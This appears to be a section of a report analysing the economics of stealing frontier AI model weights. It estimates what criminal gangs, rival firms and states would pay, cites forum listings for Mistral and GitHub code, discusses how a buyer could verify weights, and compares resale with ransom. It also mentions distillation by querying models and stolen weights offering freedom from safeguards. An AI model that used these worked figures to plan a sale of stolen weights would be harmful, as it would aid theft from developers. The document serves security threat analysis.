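Other criminals are the easiest buyers to reach. In March 2026 a group called SnowTeam announced Leak Bazaar, a marketplace for stolen corporate data, according to Sophos. The hypothetical gang described earlier would make an extra $100,000 a month with a stolen frontier model but spend $27,000 to $54,000 more on servers. Five months' use would therefore be worth $230,000 to $365,000 to it, and it would want to pay less than that. The seller could supply several gangs, but they would all be looking for the same software flaws, and any of them could leak the files.

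A rival AI company could afford much more, but it has good reasons not to buy. Banerjee points out that weights reveal a model's architecture and not much else, so the company would get one model without learning how to build the next. Buying them would be a crime that its employees could report and the seller could use for blackmail. If the company offered the model to customers, the original developer might recognise it. The company can also get some of the benefit more cheaply by asking a model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This breaks the developer's terms, but it is easier to deny than buying stolen files. Anthropic has accused Chinese firms of using large networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents.

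Banerjee thinks states might pay $100 million or more, but gives three reasons to doubt it: open models may be only a couple of months behind, a state couldn't profit from offering the model publicly, and it would learn little about AI research from the weights alone. Banerjee also assumes that only countries racing to build the most advanced AI would buy. The $100 million figure is a guess, not based on any known sale. The countries most likely to be interested also have hackers who could attempt the theft themselves. Groups in RAND's OC4 category, which includes many state-sponsored ones, have budgets of up to $10 million per operation. Even if only one attempt in four succeeded, a state would spend about $40 million to get the weights, so it would pay a gang $100 million only if it were in a hurry. The gang would also have no way to make an intelligence service pay.

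### Prices on criminal forums

Criminals have advertised data from AI companies, but there is no public record of anyone selling a frontier developer's weights. TeamPCP asked $25,000 for Mistral's code, a price TechRadar described as flexible. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, isn't mainly an AI company, but its code is a useful comparison. According to MyBroadband, the same group listed GitHub's source code at a starting price of $50,000 and later said it had been offered $95,000. Positive Technologies' *Sale of access to an AI-project* (2026) records a smaller listing for remote access to the server of an unnamed AI service. The seller claimed that the service had 10 million users and that the access included all their conversations.

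| Goods | Asking price | Highest claimed offer | Confirmed sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 450 of Mistral's code repositories | $25,000 | None reported | None |
| GitHub's source code and about 4,000 repositories | From $50,000 | $95,000, according to the seller | None |
| Access to an unnamed AI service's server | $10,000 | None reported | None |

Even the $95,000 offer, if it was real, would cover less than a third of the $300,000 the hypothetical gang spent on the theft. Frontier weights should fetch more than source code, because a buyer with the right hardware can run the model. But a gang advertising weights on the same forums would be asking far more than any seller there is known to have received for an AI company's data.

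### Proving the goods and promising not to resell

Forum buyers often can't check what they are paying for. TeamPCP advertised Mistral's code without samples or technical proof and referred buyers to its previous attacks, according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*. The person who offered similar files in September had joined the forum that month, had written four posts, and wanted payment in Monero, a cryptocurrency that is hard to trace. A buyer could have checked whether the material was new by looking for files dated after the May breach, but TechRadar notes that the buyer would have had to pay first.

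Weights are even harder to check. The developer can compare a small piece with its own copy, but anyone else would see only a list of numbers. If the seller hands over everything, the buyer no longer needs to pay. The seller could let the buyer question the model, but might be relaying the questions to a commercial service. A demonstration of a withheld model would be more convincing, since few people have access to one. The two sides could also test the files on a server with no internet connection, but the server would need enough memory for the whole model, and each side would have to trust the other not to take the files or the money.

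A buyer should also pay less if the seller might sell the files again. Suppose a model is worth $1 million to a buyer who has the only stolen copy and $400,000 if someone else has one too. If the buyer expects a 50% chance of a second sale, it should offer no more than $700,000. The two listings of Mistral's code suggest that buyers are right to worry about this.

### A price that falls every month

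Checking and bargaining take time, and the weights lose value as open models catch up. Suppose a gang could sell a model for $6 million on the day of the theft, and the price then falls by $1 million a month. A sale that closes after five months would bring in $1 million. A successful theft cost $1.2 million on average in the earlier example, so the gang would lose money on any sale it closed after about 4.8 months.

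Real prices would probably fall in jumps. The value of a stolen copy of Mythos Preview would have dropped sharply when Zhipu published GLM-5.3. Zhipu had announced the model two weeks earlier, so a careful buyer would have waited. The price would fall more slowly if open models took longer to catch up. Positive Technologies and ITMO University put the lag on hacking tasks at 5 to 13 months, Kommersant reports. With a 13-month lag, the same $6 million model would still be worth about $3.7 million after five months.

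### When resale would beat a ransom

Demanding a ransom avoids some of these problems, because the gang knows whom to ask and the developer can quickly confirm that the files are real. Resale pays better only if a buyer values the model enough to outbid the developer or is much more likely to pay.

Selling stolen weights is unlikely to bring in more than ransoming them to the developer if the model is already on public sale. Buyers can rent such a model, so the files offer them only privacy and freedom from safeguards, while the developer has a large income to protect. A sale could bring in more than a ransom if the developer has withheld the model, because buyers have almost no other way to get it and the developer, which may earn little from it, would lose fewer sales if the weights were published. The ransom might still be large if the model were dangerous enough for a government to want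 the files kept private.

Suppose a gang steals a withheld model and thinks there is a 15 percent chance that the developer will pay a $20 million ransom. Demanding the ransom is then worth $3 million on average. The gang also knows one buyer who would pay $40 million, and thinks it has a 20 percent chance of completing that sale, which makes the sale worth $8 million on average. If the buyer would pay only $10 million, the sale would be worth $2 million, and the ransom would be the better choice.

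The most plausible buyer at such prices would be a state or company that wanted the model for its own AI research. Banerjee's example is an unreleased model that makes research five times as fast. A buyer with enough computing power could do two and a half years of research in six months, which would be worth far more than anything an extortion gang could do with the files.

The gang could quietly look for a buyer and demand a ransom later if it didn't find one. But in the earlier ransom example, the most the developer would pay fell by $30 million each month.
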